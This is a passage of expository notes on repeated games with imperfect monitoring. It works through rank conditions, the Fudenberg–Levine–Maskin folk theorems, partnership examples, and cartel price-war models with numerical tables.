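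The profile's score is its expected total payoff, 0.99 · 4 + 0.01 · 2 = 3.98. If partner 2 shirks with a smaller probability ε, the score is 4 − 2ε. The maximal score k*(1, 1) is therefore 4, even though no profile attains it and EE's score is only 10/3.

The partners must mix differently, because if both worked with probability 0.99, their matrices would again be identical and the rank would be 2.

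### One good profile makes many

In version C, the pure profile ES has pairwise full rank. If partner 1 deviates from it, nobody works, and if partner 2 deviates, both work. The profile in the example comes from mixing a little of ES into EE. Manea notes that the same method works in general. Mixing a full-rank profile into any other profile with small probability gives full-rank profiles arbitrarily close to the original, so the full-rank profiles are dense.

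To see why, let α̂ have pairwise full rank for players i and j, and let α be any other profile. Suppose each player mixes their action in α, with weight 1 − ε, and their action in α̂, with weight ε. Every entry of the stacked matrix is then a polynomial in ε. At ε = 1, the matrix has rank |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1, so some square submatrix of that size has a nonzero determinant. This determinant is also a polynomial in ε, and because it is nonzero at ε = 1, it has only finitely many roots. The mixed profile therefore has pairwise full rank for all but finitely many values of ε, including all sufficiently small positive ones. In version C, the determinant is 0.06ε, which is zero only at ε = 0, where the profile is EE.

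Different pairs of players may need different profiles α̂, but a single profile can work for all of them because a small enough change in a profile preserves full rank. After finding a nearby profile that gives one pair full rank, we can make a still smaller adjustment that gives the next pair full rank without losing it for the first, and repeat this for the remaining pairs.

Levin therefore requires the pairwise condition to hold at some profile for each pair of players, rather than at every profile. If it holds, every pure profile has full-rank profiles nearby with almost the same payoffs, and k*(λ) equals the highest weighted payoff in the stage game in every regular direction. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* describes randomization as enlarging the set of detectable deviations. Mixing cannot produce a full-rank profile when there is none to start from, as in version A.

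### When the rank condition almost fails

A rank condition either holds or fails, but the transfers it guarantees can be very large. In version C, the transfer after "good" is 10/ε, so moving closer to EE raises both the score and the size of the transfers. At ε = 0.01, the continuation payoffs must differ by 1,000 · (1 − δ)/δ between signals. The partners' payoffs can range only from 0 to 8/3, so δ must be above 0.997 just to fit this difference into that range.

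For a single player's deviation, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, calculate how much payments have to vary. They measure the detectability of a deviation from a to a′ by

χ² = Σ [p(y|a) − p(y|a′)]² / p(y|a), summed over all signals y,

and show that, if the deviation gains g today, the smallest variance of continuation payoffs that deters it is inversely proportional to χ². In units of one period's payoff, it is g²/χ². At EE in version A, χ² is 0.09/0.9 + 0.09/0.1 = 1, so the variance must be at least 1. The bonus of 1/3 and fine of 3 have exactly this variance. If shirking raised the chance of a bad signal only from 0.1 to 0.13, χ² would fall to 0.01, the variance would have to be 100, and the bonus and fine would be ten times as large.

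In version C, the partners can detect each other's shirking about as easily as in version A, since χ² for partner 1 is 1.05, but they can barely tell the two deviations apart. Fines that destroy value could be small, but transfers have to be large. For a fixed signal and players of unlimited patience, the size of the transfers doesn't matter, and as Wolitzky says, a folk theorem needs only that the payments exist.

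### Getting by with fewer signals

Pairwise full rank requires at least |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1 signals for every pair of players. If two players each choose among 100 effort levels, the condition requires at least 199 signals. Many of these signals are needed to distinguish each player's own actions from one another, which enforcement may not require.

Pairwise identifiability keeps only the comparison between players. A profile has this property for players i and j if

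rank Pᵢⱼ(α) = rank Pᵢ(α₋ᵢ) + rank Pⱼ(α₋ⱼ) − 1.

The spans of the two sets of rows then share only the multiples of the signal distribution under α, although each player may have deviations that do not change that distribution. The condition and individual full rank for both players are together equivalent to pairwise full rank.

Three signals can be enough, however many actions there are. Suppose everyone sees one of three signals each period: a fault in partner 1's work, a fault in partner 2's work, or no fault. The probability of a fault in a partner's work depends only on that partner's effort, so changing that effort shifts probability only between "fault in that partner's work" and "no fault". Each partner's matrix has rank 2 even with 100 effort levels, and the stacked matrix has rank 3.

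A pure profile that is enforceable and pairwise identifiable for all pairs is orthogonally enforceable in every regular direction. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin stated this lemma in their 1994 article, but Songzi Du later found that the proof was wrong. Their *Erratum* gives a new proof by duality.

If a profile is enforceable and pairwise identifiable, orthogonal payments in a direction that weights two players can deter both of them. Otherwise, by duality, some combination of the two players' deviations would be profitable on balance and have effects on the signal's distribution that cancel out. Under pairwise identifiability, the effects can cancel only if each player's deviations, taken alone, leave that distribution unchanged. At least one player would then have a profitable deviation that nobody could detect, so the profile would not be enforceable. The circle argument extends the result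 to more than two players.

The profile must also be enforceable. Pareto-efficient pure profiles always are if each player's realized payoff depends only on their own action and the signal, as in the partnership game. An undetectable deviation by player i doesn't change the signal distribution, so it doesn't affect anyone else's expected payoff. If it benefited player i, the original profile would not have been efficient. Undetectable deviations from an efficient profile are therefore never profitable, so they don't need to be deterred.

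Pairwise identifiability always holds when the signal has a product structure, as in version B. This means that the public signal is a list with one component yⁱ for each player, that the distribution of yⁱ depends only on player i's action, and that the components are independent given the actions:

p(y|a) = p¹(y¹|a₁) · p²(y²|a₂) · … · pᴺ(yᴺ|a_N).

Suppose a linear combination of player i's rows equals one of player j's rows. Player j cannot affect the component yⁱ, so j's combination has a marginal on yⁱ that is a multiple of the distribution of yⁱ under α. Since the two combinations are equal, i's has the same marginal. But i's actions affect only yⁱ, so i's combination is a multiple of the whole signal distribution under α. The spans of the two sets of rows therefore share only multiples of that distribution, as pairwise identifiability requires.

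With a product structure, one binary component per player is enough to tell players apart, so two players with 100 effort levels each need four signals instead of 199. The assumption is restrictive because it excludes any signal that depends on joint output, such as a market price or the success of a shared project. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* calls it very special but notes that it covers some important classes of games. These include principal–agent games, where only one side's actions are hard to observe, and games where players have independent private information.

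## The folk theorems of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin

Let V* be the set of feasible payoffs that give every player at least the minmax payoff. Patient players lose almost nothing to noise if Q, the bound built from the scores, is as large as V*. To prove a folk theorem, we therefore check the score in every direction. The rank conditions are enough for directions that put weight on several players. Directions that put weight on a single player need separate arguments, and these directions determine how severe the punishments can be.

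### Three versions of the theorem

*Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), a short memo on the article, lists three versions:

| Version | Condition on the signal | Payoffs that patient players can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Every pure profile is pairwise identifiable | Those better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game |
| Full rank | At least one profile, possibly mixed, has pairwise full rank | The same |
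| Minmax | Either condition above, and every pure profile has individual full rank | Those that give everyone more than the minmax payoff |

Each version requires the set of payoffs in the last column to have a nonempty interior. For every payoff vector v in that interior, there is a δ̄ < 1 such that v belongs to E(δ) for all δ between δ̄ and 1. The proofs also assume that a player's realized payoff depends only on the player's own action and the signal.

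Neither of the first two conditions implies the other. With three signals (a fault in partner 1's work, a fault in partner 2's work or no fault) and 100 effort levels for each partner, every profile is pairwise identifiable but none has pairwise full rank. In version C, where the signal depends only on how many partners work, ES has pairwise full rank but EE is not pairwise identifiable.

The full-rank condition holds for almost all signal distributions if there are enough signals. According to the memo, it is enough to have as many signals as any two players have actions in total. The reason is clear at a pure profile, where the stacked matrix for players i and j contains |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1 different distributions. Distributions chosen at random are linearly independent with probability 1 if there are at least as many signals as distributions.

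Wolitzky teaches a simpler condition, which requires every Pareto-efficient profile to have pairwise full rank. (A profile is Pareto-efficient if nothing feasible would make one player better off without hurting another.) This shortens the proof because the efficient profiles attain their full scores themselves. But the simpler condition excludes version C, where EE is efficient and lacks pairwise full rank. The original condition covers version C because the partners can mix a little of ES into EE.

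The identifiability version of the theorem covers only payoffs that the players can reach by averaging over efficient profiles and the Nash equilibrium. This restriction is needed because a player may be able to waste some of their own payoff without affecting the signal. Payoff vectors that require this waste are feasible, but no equilibrium can include it, since nobody would notice if the player stopped.

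### Directions that weight several players

When λ puts weight on at least two players, pairwise full rank makes k*(λ) equal to the highest weighted payoff in the stage game. This holds even if the best profile lacks full rank, as long as mixtures close to it have full rank.

When some weights are negative, the best profile is often inefficient. In the partnership game, for example, the best profile in the direction (−1, −1) is SS. Wolitzky's condition also covers these directions, because every game has at least one efficient pure profile, and mixing a little of it into an inefficient profile produces full rank.

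The version of the folk theorem that assumes pairwise identifiability uses efficient profiles in the directions λ where they are best, and the stage-game equilibrium in the other directions. Efficient profiles are enforceable, and pairwise identifiability makes them orthogonally enforceable. The stage-game equilibrium needs no incentives from continuation payoffs.

### Maximizing one player's payoff

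In the direction eᵢ, which puts weight only on player i, transfers must satisfy xᵢ(y) ≤ 0. The players can therefore punish i but not reward i, and any punishment that occurs with positive probability lowers the score.

Player i, however, needs no incentive, because at the profile with the highest uᵢ, player i is already playing a best reply. A better reply would produce a profile with an even higher uᵢ. So xᵢ can be zero after every signal. The other players may want to deviate, but their payments have no weight in this direction, so they can be as large as necessary.

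We still need to check that such payments exist. If several profiles give player i the maximum payoff, we choose the one with the highest total payoff for the other players. This profile is Pareto-efficient and therefore enforceable. Wolitzky instead gets enforceability by assuming that every pure profile has individual full rank. In either case, k*(eᵢ) is the highest payoff that player i can get in the stage game.

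### Making the punishers punish

In the direction −eᵢ, the aim is to hold player i's payoff down. The Nash-threat versions do this with a stage-game equilibrium. Since no player gains by deviating from it, the score is at least minus player i's payoff in that equilibrium. This is enough for payoffs that every player prefers to the equilibrium, but not for payoffs that give some player less.

To hold player i to the minmax payoff, the other players must choose the actions that hurt player i most, while player i plays a best reply. Player i again needs no payments, but the punishers may gain by deviating. If the punishment requires them to randomize, they must also be indifferent between the actions they mix. Individual full rank allows payments that make each punisher indifferent among all actions, which solves both problems. These payments do not have to balance, since only player i's payoff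 has weight.

Matching pennies with a cost shows what is at stake. Player 1 wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 2 has no stake in the result, but showing heads costs player 2 1 and showing tails is free. To hold player 1 to the minmax payoff of 0, player 2 must show each side half the time. Suppose a public signal reports player 2's coin correctly with probability 0.8. A bonus of 5/3 whenever the signal is "heads" gives player 2

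−1 + 0.8 · 5/3 = 1/3 from heads, and 0.2 · 5/3 = 1/3 from tails.

Player 2 is therefore willing to randomize, and player 1 gets 0 without any payment. If the signal carried no information about player 2's coin, player 2 would always show tails. Player 1 would then win 1 in every period of every perfect public equilibrium, although the minmax payoff is 0. (Player 1's winnings would have to go into an account that neither player could inspect, or they would reveal player 2's coin.)

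For the minmax folk theorem, Wolitzky requires that for each player i some minmax profile has individual full rank for all the punishers. The 1994 condition is about pure profiles, but the minmax profile may be mixed. For each fixed action of player i, the entries of each punisher's matrix are polynomials in the other punishers' mixing probabilities. The matrix has full rank at pure profiles, so it can lose rank only at exceptional mixtures. Since player i has finitely many actions, the punishers can choose mixtures arbitrarily close to the minmax ones that preserve full rank whatever player i does. Player i's best reply to these mixtures gives almost exactly the minmax payoff, so k*(−eᵢ) is minus that payoff.

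Mixed punishments also complicate the folk theorem for observed actions. Manea explains that the punishers' later rewards must depend on which actions they drew during the punishment, so that every sequence of draws is equally good for them.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* requires the same strategies to remain an equilibrium when δ changes, so future rewards cannot create this indifference. Punishers may mix only between actions that give them the same payoff today, which can raise the lowest enforceable payoff above the ordinary minmax. In the coin game, heads always gives player 2 a lower payoff than tails, so player 2 could not mix at all and player 1 would get at least 1. With this new minmax, a folk theorem holds if public randomization is available and the noisy signals have a product structure and individual full rank.

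### From the scores to the folk theorem

Under the conditions of the minmax version, V* lies inside Q because every half-space that defines Q contains V*. In the directions −eᵢ, the half-spaces contain all payoff vectors that give player i at least the minmax payoff. In all other directions, the score equals the highest weighted payoff in the stage game, which no feasible payoff exceeds. Since Q always lies inside V*, the two sets are equal. By the convergence theorem, E(δ) tends to V* as δ tends to 1.

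For the Nash-threat versions, the same comparison shows that any smooth set of payoffs strictly inside the region covered by the theorem lies in the interior of Q, so the set is self-generating when the players are patient enough.

In version B of the partnership game, which has a separate signal for each partner, every profile has pairwise full rank. Four directions are enough to determine Q:

| Direction | Best profiles | Score | Resulting constraint |
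|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | EE and ES | 8 | v₁ + 3v₂ ≤ 8 |
| (3, 1) | EE and SE | 8 | 3v₁ + v₂ ≤ 8 |
| (−1, 0) | SS | 0 | v₁ ≥ 0 |
| (0, −1) | SS | 0 | v₂ ≥ 0 |

These constraints describe exactly the quadrilateral V*, and the remaining directions exclude nothing more. For example, the score of 4 in the direction (1, 1) follows from adding the first two constraints, and the score of 3 in the direction (1, 0) is weaker than the limit of 8/3 that the full set of constraints already implies.

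The transfers for EE in the direction (1, 3) are very unequal. When only partner 1's signal is bad, partner 1 loses 10/3 and partner 2 gains 10/9. When only partner 2's signal is bad, partner 2 loses 10/3 and partner 1 gains 10. The weighted sum of the transfers is zero in both cases because partner 2's payoff counts three times as much. On average, partner 1 gets 2 + 2/3 and partner 2 gets 2 − 2/9, so the weighted payoff is still 8.

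### What patience does not settle

No single discount factor works for the whole interior of V*. If one did in version B, E(δ) would contain payoffs arbitrarily close to (2, 2). Since E(δ) is closed, it would also contain (2, 2), which noise makes impossible at any δ below 1. The required discount factor therefore approaches 1 as the target approaches (2, 2). For any closed set of payoffs that stays away from the boundary of V*, a single threshold works for every payoff in the set.

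The theorem shows that equilibrium payoffs can approximate efficient ones, but it does not guarantee that players can attain efficient payoffs exactly. Fudenberg and colleagues give a separate sufficient condition for exact efficiency.

The theorem also does not predict which equilibrium the players will choose. Patient partners in version B can each get nearly 2, but they can also shirk forever, or play an equilibrium in which one of them gets almost 8/3 and the other almost nothing. Economists sometimes implicitly assume, as Wolitzky notes, that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists, but the theorem does not imply that they will.

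### Strict incentives

Many of the equilibria in these proofs leave players indifferent between following the strategy and deviating. Wolitzky gives conditions for a version of the folk theorem in which every deviation makes the deviator strictly worse off. Every pure profile must have pairwise full rank for all pairs, every signal must have positive probability whatever the players do, and each player must have a minmax profile in pure actions.

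Pure actions are necessary because a player who randomizes must be indifferent among the actions he mixes. Pairwise full rank at a pure profile lets the players freely choose the expected payment after each deviation, so they can make the deviator worse off. Every public history can occur because every signal has positive probability, so a deviation after any history lowers the player's expected payoff.

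Version B meets all three conditions. When the transfer for a bad signal rises from 10/3 to 4, a partner who shirks saves an effort cost of 1 but loses 0.3 · 4 = 1.2 in expected transfers. The transfers still cancel on average, so the incentives are strict without lowering the score. The partners would still work if effort cost 1.1.

When a direction weights only player i, that player may have several best replies to a punishment. Fines are impossible in this case, so only a bonus can make the prescribed reply strictly better. A tiny bonus is enough, and the slight reduction in the score does not matter for payoffs strictly inside V*.

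### Partnerships and cartels

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin list partnerships, oligopolies, principal–agent relationships and mechanism design among the applications of their results. The theorem helped explain why earlier economists had found that even patient players in partnerships and oligopolies could not cooperate efficiently.

Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin had constructed a partnership game in which equilibrium payoffs remain bounded away from efficiency no matter how patient the partners are. According to the 1994 article, as quoted in the memo, this example depends on there being few public outcomes relative to the number of actions, so the result about almost all signal distributions does not apply.

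The cause is different in the cartel models of Green and Porter and of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, where the equilibria are inefficient only because they are symmetric. Manea's formula for Green and Porter's price wars shows the cost. Measure payoffs relative to ordinary competition, which gives each firm 0. Let each firm earn u per period from collusion, and let a price war of T periods follow each low price. If the price stays high with probability p when everyone colludes, a firm's average payoff at the start of a collusive phase is

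v = (1 − δ)u / [1 − δp − δᵀ⁺¹(1 − p)].

As δ tends to 1, the average payoff tends to u / [1 + T(1 − p)], which is u times the share of periods spent colluding. A shorter price war raises this payoff, but firms will cheat if the war is too short. With the numbers from version A (u = 2, p = 0.9, a gain of 1 from cheating, and a probability of 0.6 that the price stays high after cheating), the shortest war that deters cheating lasts two periods in the limit. The average payoff is then 2/1.2 = 5/3, the same limit as for partners who always act alike.

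Asymmetric behaviour can remove this loss even though the price depends only on total output. Suppose two firms each choose an output of 1, 2 or 3. When both produce 2, a deviation by either firm changes the total from 4 to 3 or 5, so the firms cannot tell from the price who deviated. If firm 1 produces 1 and firm 2 produces 3, the total is again 4, but firm 1 can only raise it, to 5 or 6, and firm 2 can only lower it, to 2 or 3.

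This profile has pairwise full rank if the price distributions for the five possible totals are linearly independent, which requires at least five possible prices. Mixing a little of this profile into the symmetric one then restores the folk theorem. The firms can shift future market share from one to the other instead of starting a price war.

### Employers and workers

In a principal–agent relationship, an employer pays a wage that both sides can see, and a worker chooses a hidden effort that affects output only with some probability. Only the worker can be to blame for bad output, so the players can always provide incentives by moving value from the worker to the employer.

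In a one-period contract, pay has to depend on output, and a risk-averse worker has to be compensated for that variation. In a long relationship, the employer can spread the consequences of one bad result over many later periods. At δ = 0.99, a punishment worth 3 in a single period becomes a reduction of about 0.03 in the worker's average future payoff. The compensation needed for risk grows roughly with the square of the variation, so many small adjustments require much less of it than a few large ones. A payoff set with a smooth boundary leaves room for incentives for the same reason.

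### Private information and one-period contracts

The theory also applies when players see each other's actions but not the information behind them. Suppose two colleagues share a van. Each day, each colleague's need for it is independently high or low with equal probability. The van is worth 4 to a colleague with a high need and 1 to a colleague with a low need. They announce their needs at the same time. If only one announces a high need, that colleague gets the van. Otherwise, a coin toss decides who gets it.

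An action here is a rule for turning needs into announcements. Everyone hears each announcement, but only the colleague who made it knows whether it was true. If each colleague cares only about getting the van that day, both always announce a high need. Each then gets the van half the time, regardless of need, for an average payoff of 1.25. Honest announcements would give each an average of 1.625.

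When the other colleague is honest, announcing a high need raises the chance of getting the van from 1/4 to 3/4. This gain is worth 1/2 to someone with a low need and 2 to someone with a high need. Honesty is therefore optimal in both cases if anyone who announces a high need has to pay the other colleague 1. On average, each colleague pays 1/2 and receives 1/2, and the payments always sum to zero.

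Individual full rank fails in this example because there are four rules (honesty, always "high", always "low" and the reverse of the truth) but only two possible announcements. A colleague who ignored their need and tossed a coin each day would produce the same distribution of announcements as an honest one, so the deviation could not be detected from any record. But the coin tosser would not gain from it. They would get the van as often as before but not when it was most useful, and the expected payoff would fall from 1.625 to 1.25.

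Wolitzky states the general result that the Nash-threat folk theorem needs no full-rank assumption if the signal has a product structure and each player's realized payoff depends only on that player's own action and the signal. Product structure makes every profile pairwise identifiable, and no player gains from an undetectable deviation from an efficient profile. The colleagues' announcements have a product structure because their needs are independent. Patient colleagues can therefore each get close to 1.625 without money if anyone who claims a high need today gives up some priority in the future.

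If the colleagues can use money, they can sign a contract that requires a payment of 1 with each announcement of a high need, and it works even if they share the van only once. This is the article's application to one-shot games with transferable utility. Because money can divide a total payoff in any way, only the direction with equal weights matters. The orthogonal payments for that direction form a contract in which payments always add up to zero. Partners in version B could sign a similar contract and both work. In version A, every contract that induces both to work has to fine them together, so an outsider would have to collect the money.

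## What patient players achieve when signals do not identify the deviator

In version A of the partnership game, no action profile is pairwise identifiable or has pairwise full rank, so the folk theorem does not apply. Fudenberg and Levine's convergence theorem still applies because it assumes nothing about what the signal reveals. Solving the score program in every direction gives the exact limit of the equilibrium payoffs if Q has a nonempty interior.

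### The scores in version A

A partner's bonus is their payment after a good signal minus their payment after a bad one. As in the direction (1, 1), a partner is willing to work if the bonus is at least 10/3 and willing to shirk if it is at most 10/3, whatever the other partner does. Comparing the four pure profiles is therefore enough again.

**Both weights positive.** At EE, both partners lose 10/3 after a bad signal, which has probability 0.1, so the score is

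2(λ₁ + λ₂) − (1/3)(λ₁ + λ₂) = (5/3)(λ₁ + λ₂).

At ES, only partner 1 needs an incentive. Partner 1 can receive 4/3 after a good signal and lose 2 after a bad one, which averages to zero because a good signal now has probability 0.6. Partner 2 receives the opposite transfer, multiplied by λ₁/λ₂. This gives partner 2 a further reason to shirk, which is the action the profile requires. The transfers destroy no value, so ES has its full score of −λ₁ + 3λ₂. By symmetry, SE has a score of 3λ₁ − λ₂.

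EE has the highest score when neither weight is more than twice the other. Otherwise, the score is higher when one partner works alone.

**One weight negative.** The direction (−a, 1), with a > 0, favours payoffs that are high for partner 2 and low for partner 1. The natural profile is again ES, and partner 1 again needs a bonus of 10/3. But this bonus now lowers the weighted sum by 10a/3, so orthogonal enforcement requires partner 2 to receive a bonus of 10a/3 after the same signal.

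If a is at most 1, partner 2's bonus is at most 10/3, and partner 2 is still willing to shirk. The score of ES is then its full stage-game value, a + 3. If a is greater than 1, the bonus would make partner 2 work too. The most that partner 2 can receive without working is 10/3, which leaves the weighted sum of payments (10/3)(a − 1) lower after a good signal than after a bad one. Since a good signal has probability 0.6, the score of ES is

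a + 3 − 0.6 · (10/3)(a − 1) = 5 − a.

Shirking by both partners scores 0. For a ≥ 1, the other two profiles score at most 0, so the maximal score is the larger of 0 and 5 − a. The same reasoning applies with the partners' roles reversed.

When neither weight is positive, mutual shirking guarantees a score of at least 0. These directions therefore exclude only payoffs that give some partner less than the minmax payoff of 0.

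Four directions determine Q:

| Direction | Best profiles | Score | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | EE and ES | 5 | v₁ + 2v₂ ≤ 5 |
| (2, 1) | EE and SE | 5 | 2v₁ + v₂ ≤ 5 |
| (−5, 1) | SS and ES | 0 | v₂ ≤ 5v₁ |
| (1, −5) | SS and SE | 0 | v₁ ≤ 5v₂ |

Together they imply that both payoffs are nonnegative, and the remaining directions exclude nothing more. Checking the other constraints at the corners of Q, (0, 0), (5/11, 25/11), (5/3, 5/3) and (25/11, 5/11), confirms this. Q has an interior, so it is the exact limit of E(δ).

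### Two kinds of loss

Q covers about 57% of the area of V*. The corner at (2, 2) moves in to (5/3, 5/3) because both partners have to be punished after a bad signal. One partner's maximum payoff falls from 8/3 to about 2.27.

Q also excludes payoffs that are far from efficient. V* extends along both axes, up to (0, 8/3) and (8/3, 0), but Q touches the axes only at the origin. For example, (0.2, 1.5) is feasible and gives both partners more than the minmax payoff, but no perfect public equilibrium produces it at any discount factor.

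Partner 2 can do much better than partner 1 only if partner 1 often works alone. When partner 1's payoff is close to 0, there is little to take away, so the incentive has to be a reward. But the project goes well with probability 0.3 even if both partners shirk, so if partner 1 is promised 10/3 for a good signal, shirking still yields 1 on average. Partner 1 will therefore work only if today's payoff and the promised reward together are worth at least 1 on average.

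Partner 2 gets 3 from partner 1's effort and may also receive a reward after a good signal. That reward cannot exceed 10/3, or partner 2 would work too, so it adds at most 0.6 · 10/3 = 2. Partner 2 therefore gets at most 5 when partner 1 gets 1, which gives the ratio of five to one.

In version B, the players can reward both partners when partner 1's signal is good. Partner 2 cannot make that signal more likely, so partner 2's reward can be as large as the direction requires, and the payoffs near the axes are attainable.

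### Inefficiency that patience does not remove

In the partnership game in Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting and with Uniformly Inefficient Equilibria*, each of two partners chooses a continuous effort level aᵢ ≥ 0 at a cost of qaᵢ². Their project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, or with certainty if the sum is at least 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and the partners observe only whether the project succeeded.

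If the partners play once and q is at least 1, each chooses an effort of 1/(2q) and gets a payoff of 3/(4q). For q > 2, both would do better if each chose an effort of 1/q, which is efficient and gives each a payoff of 1/q.

The score program in the direction (1, 1) shows what repetition can add. Suppose both partners choose the same effort a, between 1/(2q) and 1/2. An extra unit of effort costs 2qa at the margin, while a success is directly worth only 1 to the partner, so each must lose a further 2qa − 1 after a failure. Failure has probability 1 − 2a. The highest average payoff is therefore

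2a − qa² − (1 − 2a)(2qa − 1) = 1 − 2qa + 3qa².

This is a convex function of a, so it is highest at one end of the range. At a = 1/(2q), the partners need no punishment and get the one-period equilibrium payoff of 3/(4q). At a = 1/2, success is certain unless someone shirks, so the punishment never occurs and each partner gets 1 − q/4. The second payoff is larger when q is between 1 and 3.

With q = 2.8, the possibilities are as follows:

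| Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff without punishment | Payoff after the cost of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.179 (one-period equilibrium) | 36% | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| 0.357 (efficient) | 71% | 0.357 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Patient partners do best by working harder than is efficient. They put in effort 1/2 until the first failure and then play the one-period equilibrium forever. The extra effort is wasteful in itself, but it ensures that a failure happens only if someone shirked. At the efficient effort, failures are so common that punishing them leaves the partners worse off than if they had never cooperated.

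Radner and colleagues also rule out efficient payoffs that the partners divide unequally. They show that no pure-strategy equilibrium gives the partners an average above 1 − q/4 when 2 < q < 3. Among efficient payoffs that give neither partner less than 0, the lowest average is 27/(32q). The bound is below this figure when

2 + √(5/8) < q < 3,

that is, when q is between about 2.79 and 3. A straight line then separates all equilibrium payoffs from all these efficient payoffs, and its position does not depend on the discount factor. At q = 2.8, the two averages are close, at 0.3000 and 0.3013. For q ≥ 3, the upper bound is the one-period equilibrium payoff, so repetition cannot raise the partners' average payoff at all. The article says that these results extend to mixed strategies but omits the lengthy proof.

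By contrast, Radner (1986) showed in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* that partners can sustain efficient effort if they care only about their long-run average payoff. Shirking once does not raise that average, so only persistent shirking needs to be deterred. The partners can wait for a long record before they judge each other, and a finite number of mistaken punishments does not lower the average. If they discount the future at all, shirking once is profitable unless that period's signal affects future payoffs.

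Radner and colleagues contrast partnerships with principal–agent relationships, where patient players can approach efficiency. They attribute the difference to having two players with hidden actions instead of one. If both players must be rewarded after a good outcome, their payoffs must start far enough below the efficient frontier to leave room for both rewards. But this explanation assumes that the players must be rewarded together. In version B they need not be, even though both partners' efforts are hidden there too.

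### The limit set in Fudenberg and Levine's partnership

Radner and his co-authors showed that the folk theorem failed in their game, but they did not find the limit set. Fudenberg and Levine found it for a similar game in which two partners each work or shirk. Output per partner is 1 with probability p times the number of partners who work, and 0 otherwise. Effort costs q, where p ≤ q ≤ 2p, so a partner's effort costs at least as much as that partner gains from it, but no more than the two partners gain together.

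To motivate a partner, a low output must reduce that partner's future payoff by Δ = (q − p)/p, in units of one period's payoff. If both work, output is low with probability 1 − 2p, so each partner gets at most

r = 2p − q − (1 − 2p)Δ.

If only one partner works, that partner's reward can come from the other, and the pair keeps its full total of 2p − q. The limit set depends on whether this total is greater than 2r.

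With p = 0.45 and q = 0.6, r is about 0.267, so joint effort gives a total of 0.533 and a lone worker gives 0.3. The limit set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 0.384), (0.267, 0.267) and (0.384, 0). With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, output is low so often that joint effort gives a total of only 0.133, less than the 0.2 from a lone worker. The limit set is then the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0). Patient partners who want equal payoffs do best by taking turns to work, although both would be better off if they could commit to working all the time.

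Fudenberg and Levine give the lone-worker profiles their full stage-game value in every direction whose weights have opposite signs. They do not check that the idle partner is willing to shirk, and in some of these directions the proposed continuation payoffs would make that partner work. The oversight does not change their limit set, because in their game output is never high when both shirk. A lone worker who shirked instead would have no chance of collecting a bonus for high output, so the lone worker can be held to a payoff of 0. The same shortcut in version A would wrongly add payoffs along the axes, up to (0, 2.5) and (2.5, 0).

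### Price wars

Price wars between cartel members destroy value in the same way as the partners' joint fines. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), a price war starts when the price falls below an agreed trigger price, and all firms then produce their ordinary competitive quantities until the war ends. A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, these two effects cancel at the margin.

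As with version A's trigger strategies, no firm cheats in equilibrium, so every price war starts because demand happened to be low. During the war, no firm gains by cutting output on its own, because the competitive quantities are an equilibrium of the one-period game.

The most profitable cartel of this kind generally produces more than a monopoly would, even in good times, because colluding less ambitiously reduces the temptation to cheat, so the firms need fewer or shorter price wars. Green and Porter also draw the lesson for competition policy that recurrent price wars can be part of how a successful cartel operates, as they are in their model. Economists had often interpreted such wars as failed attempts to form a cartel, and therefore as evidence that collusion was hard to sustain in that market.

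### Why optimal punishments are severe and rare

In Green and Porter's model, price wars always last the same length of time. In the optimal symmetric scheme of Abreu and colleagues, which needs only two output levels, the firms either restart the best symmetric equilibrium or begin the worst one after each period. They leave the best equilibrium when the price is in one set and return to it when the price is in another.

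For a cartel, mild punishments after a wide range of low prices are usually more wasteful than harsher punishments after a narrower range. Pearce (1992), quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that a wider range is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad, so more of the punishment falls on firms that did nothing wrong.

In version C of the partnership game, the signals are excellent, good and bad. If the partners punish only after "bad", the chance of punishment is 0.1 when both work and 0.4 when one shirks. The expected loss needed to deter shirking is then 0.1/(0.4 − 0.1) = 1/3 for each partner. If they use a milder punishment after both "good" and "bad", the chances rise to 0.5 and 0.8, and the expected loss rises to 0.5/(0.8 − 0.5) = 5/3. Each partner's payoff falls from 5/3 to 1/3. The partners therefore do best to concentrate punishment on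 the signals that most strongly indicate cheating, and to make it as severe as necessary.

### Losses from the signal and losses from symmetry

As the earlier cartel example showed, firms that may produce unequal outputs can shift market share instead of starting a price war, if there are enough possible prices. This contradicts Green and Porter's argument that firms that sell identical products and choose only their output cannot punish one firm without punishing the others. The losses in these cartel models therefore come from requiring firms to act symmetrically, rather than from the signal as in version A.

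We can separate the two sources of loss by comparing three total payoffs for patient partners: the efficient total, the highest total in any perfect public equilibrium, and the highest total if both partners must always act alike.

| Game | Efficient total | Any perfect public equilibrium | Partners always act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Version C | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Radner and colleagues, q = 2.8 | 0.714 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
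| Fudenberg and Levine, p = 0.45, q = 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Fudenberg and Levine, p = 0.3, q = 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| Partnership with Karabegovic's weaker signal | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The signal causes the drop from the first total to the second, at least when players use public strategies. Symmetry causes any further drop. In version A, acting alike rules out unequal divisions but does not lower the highest total. In version C, symmetry causes the whole loss.

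With Karabegovic's signal, both losses are large. Partners who always act alike get nothing, but if they take turns working, the idle partner can reward the one who works, and each gets a payoff close to 1.

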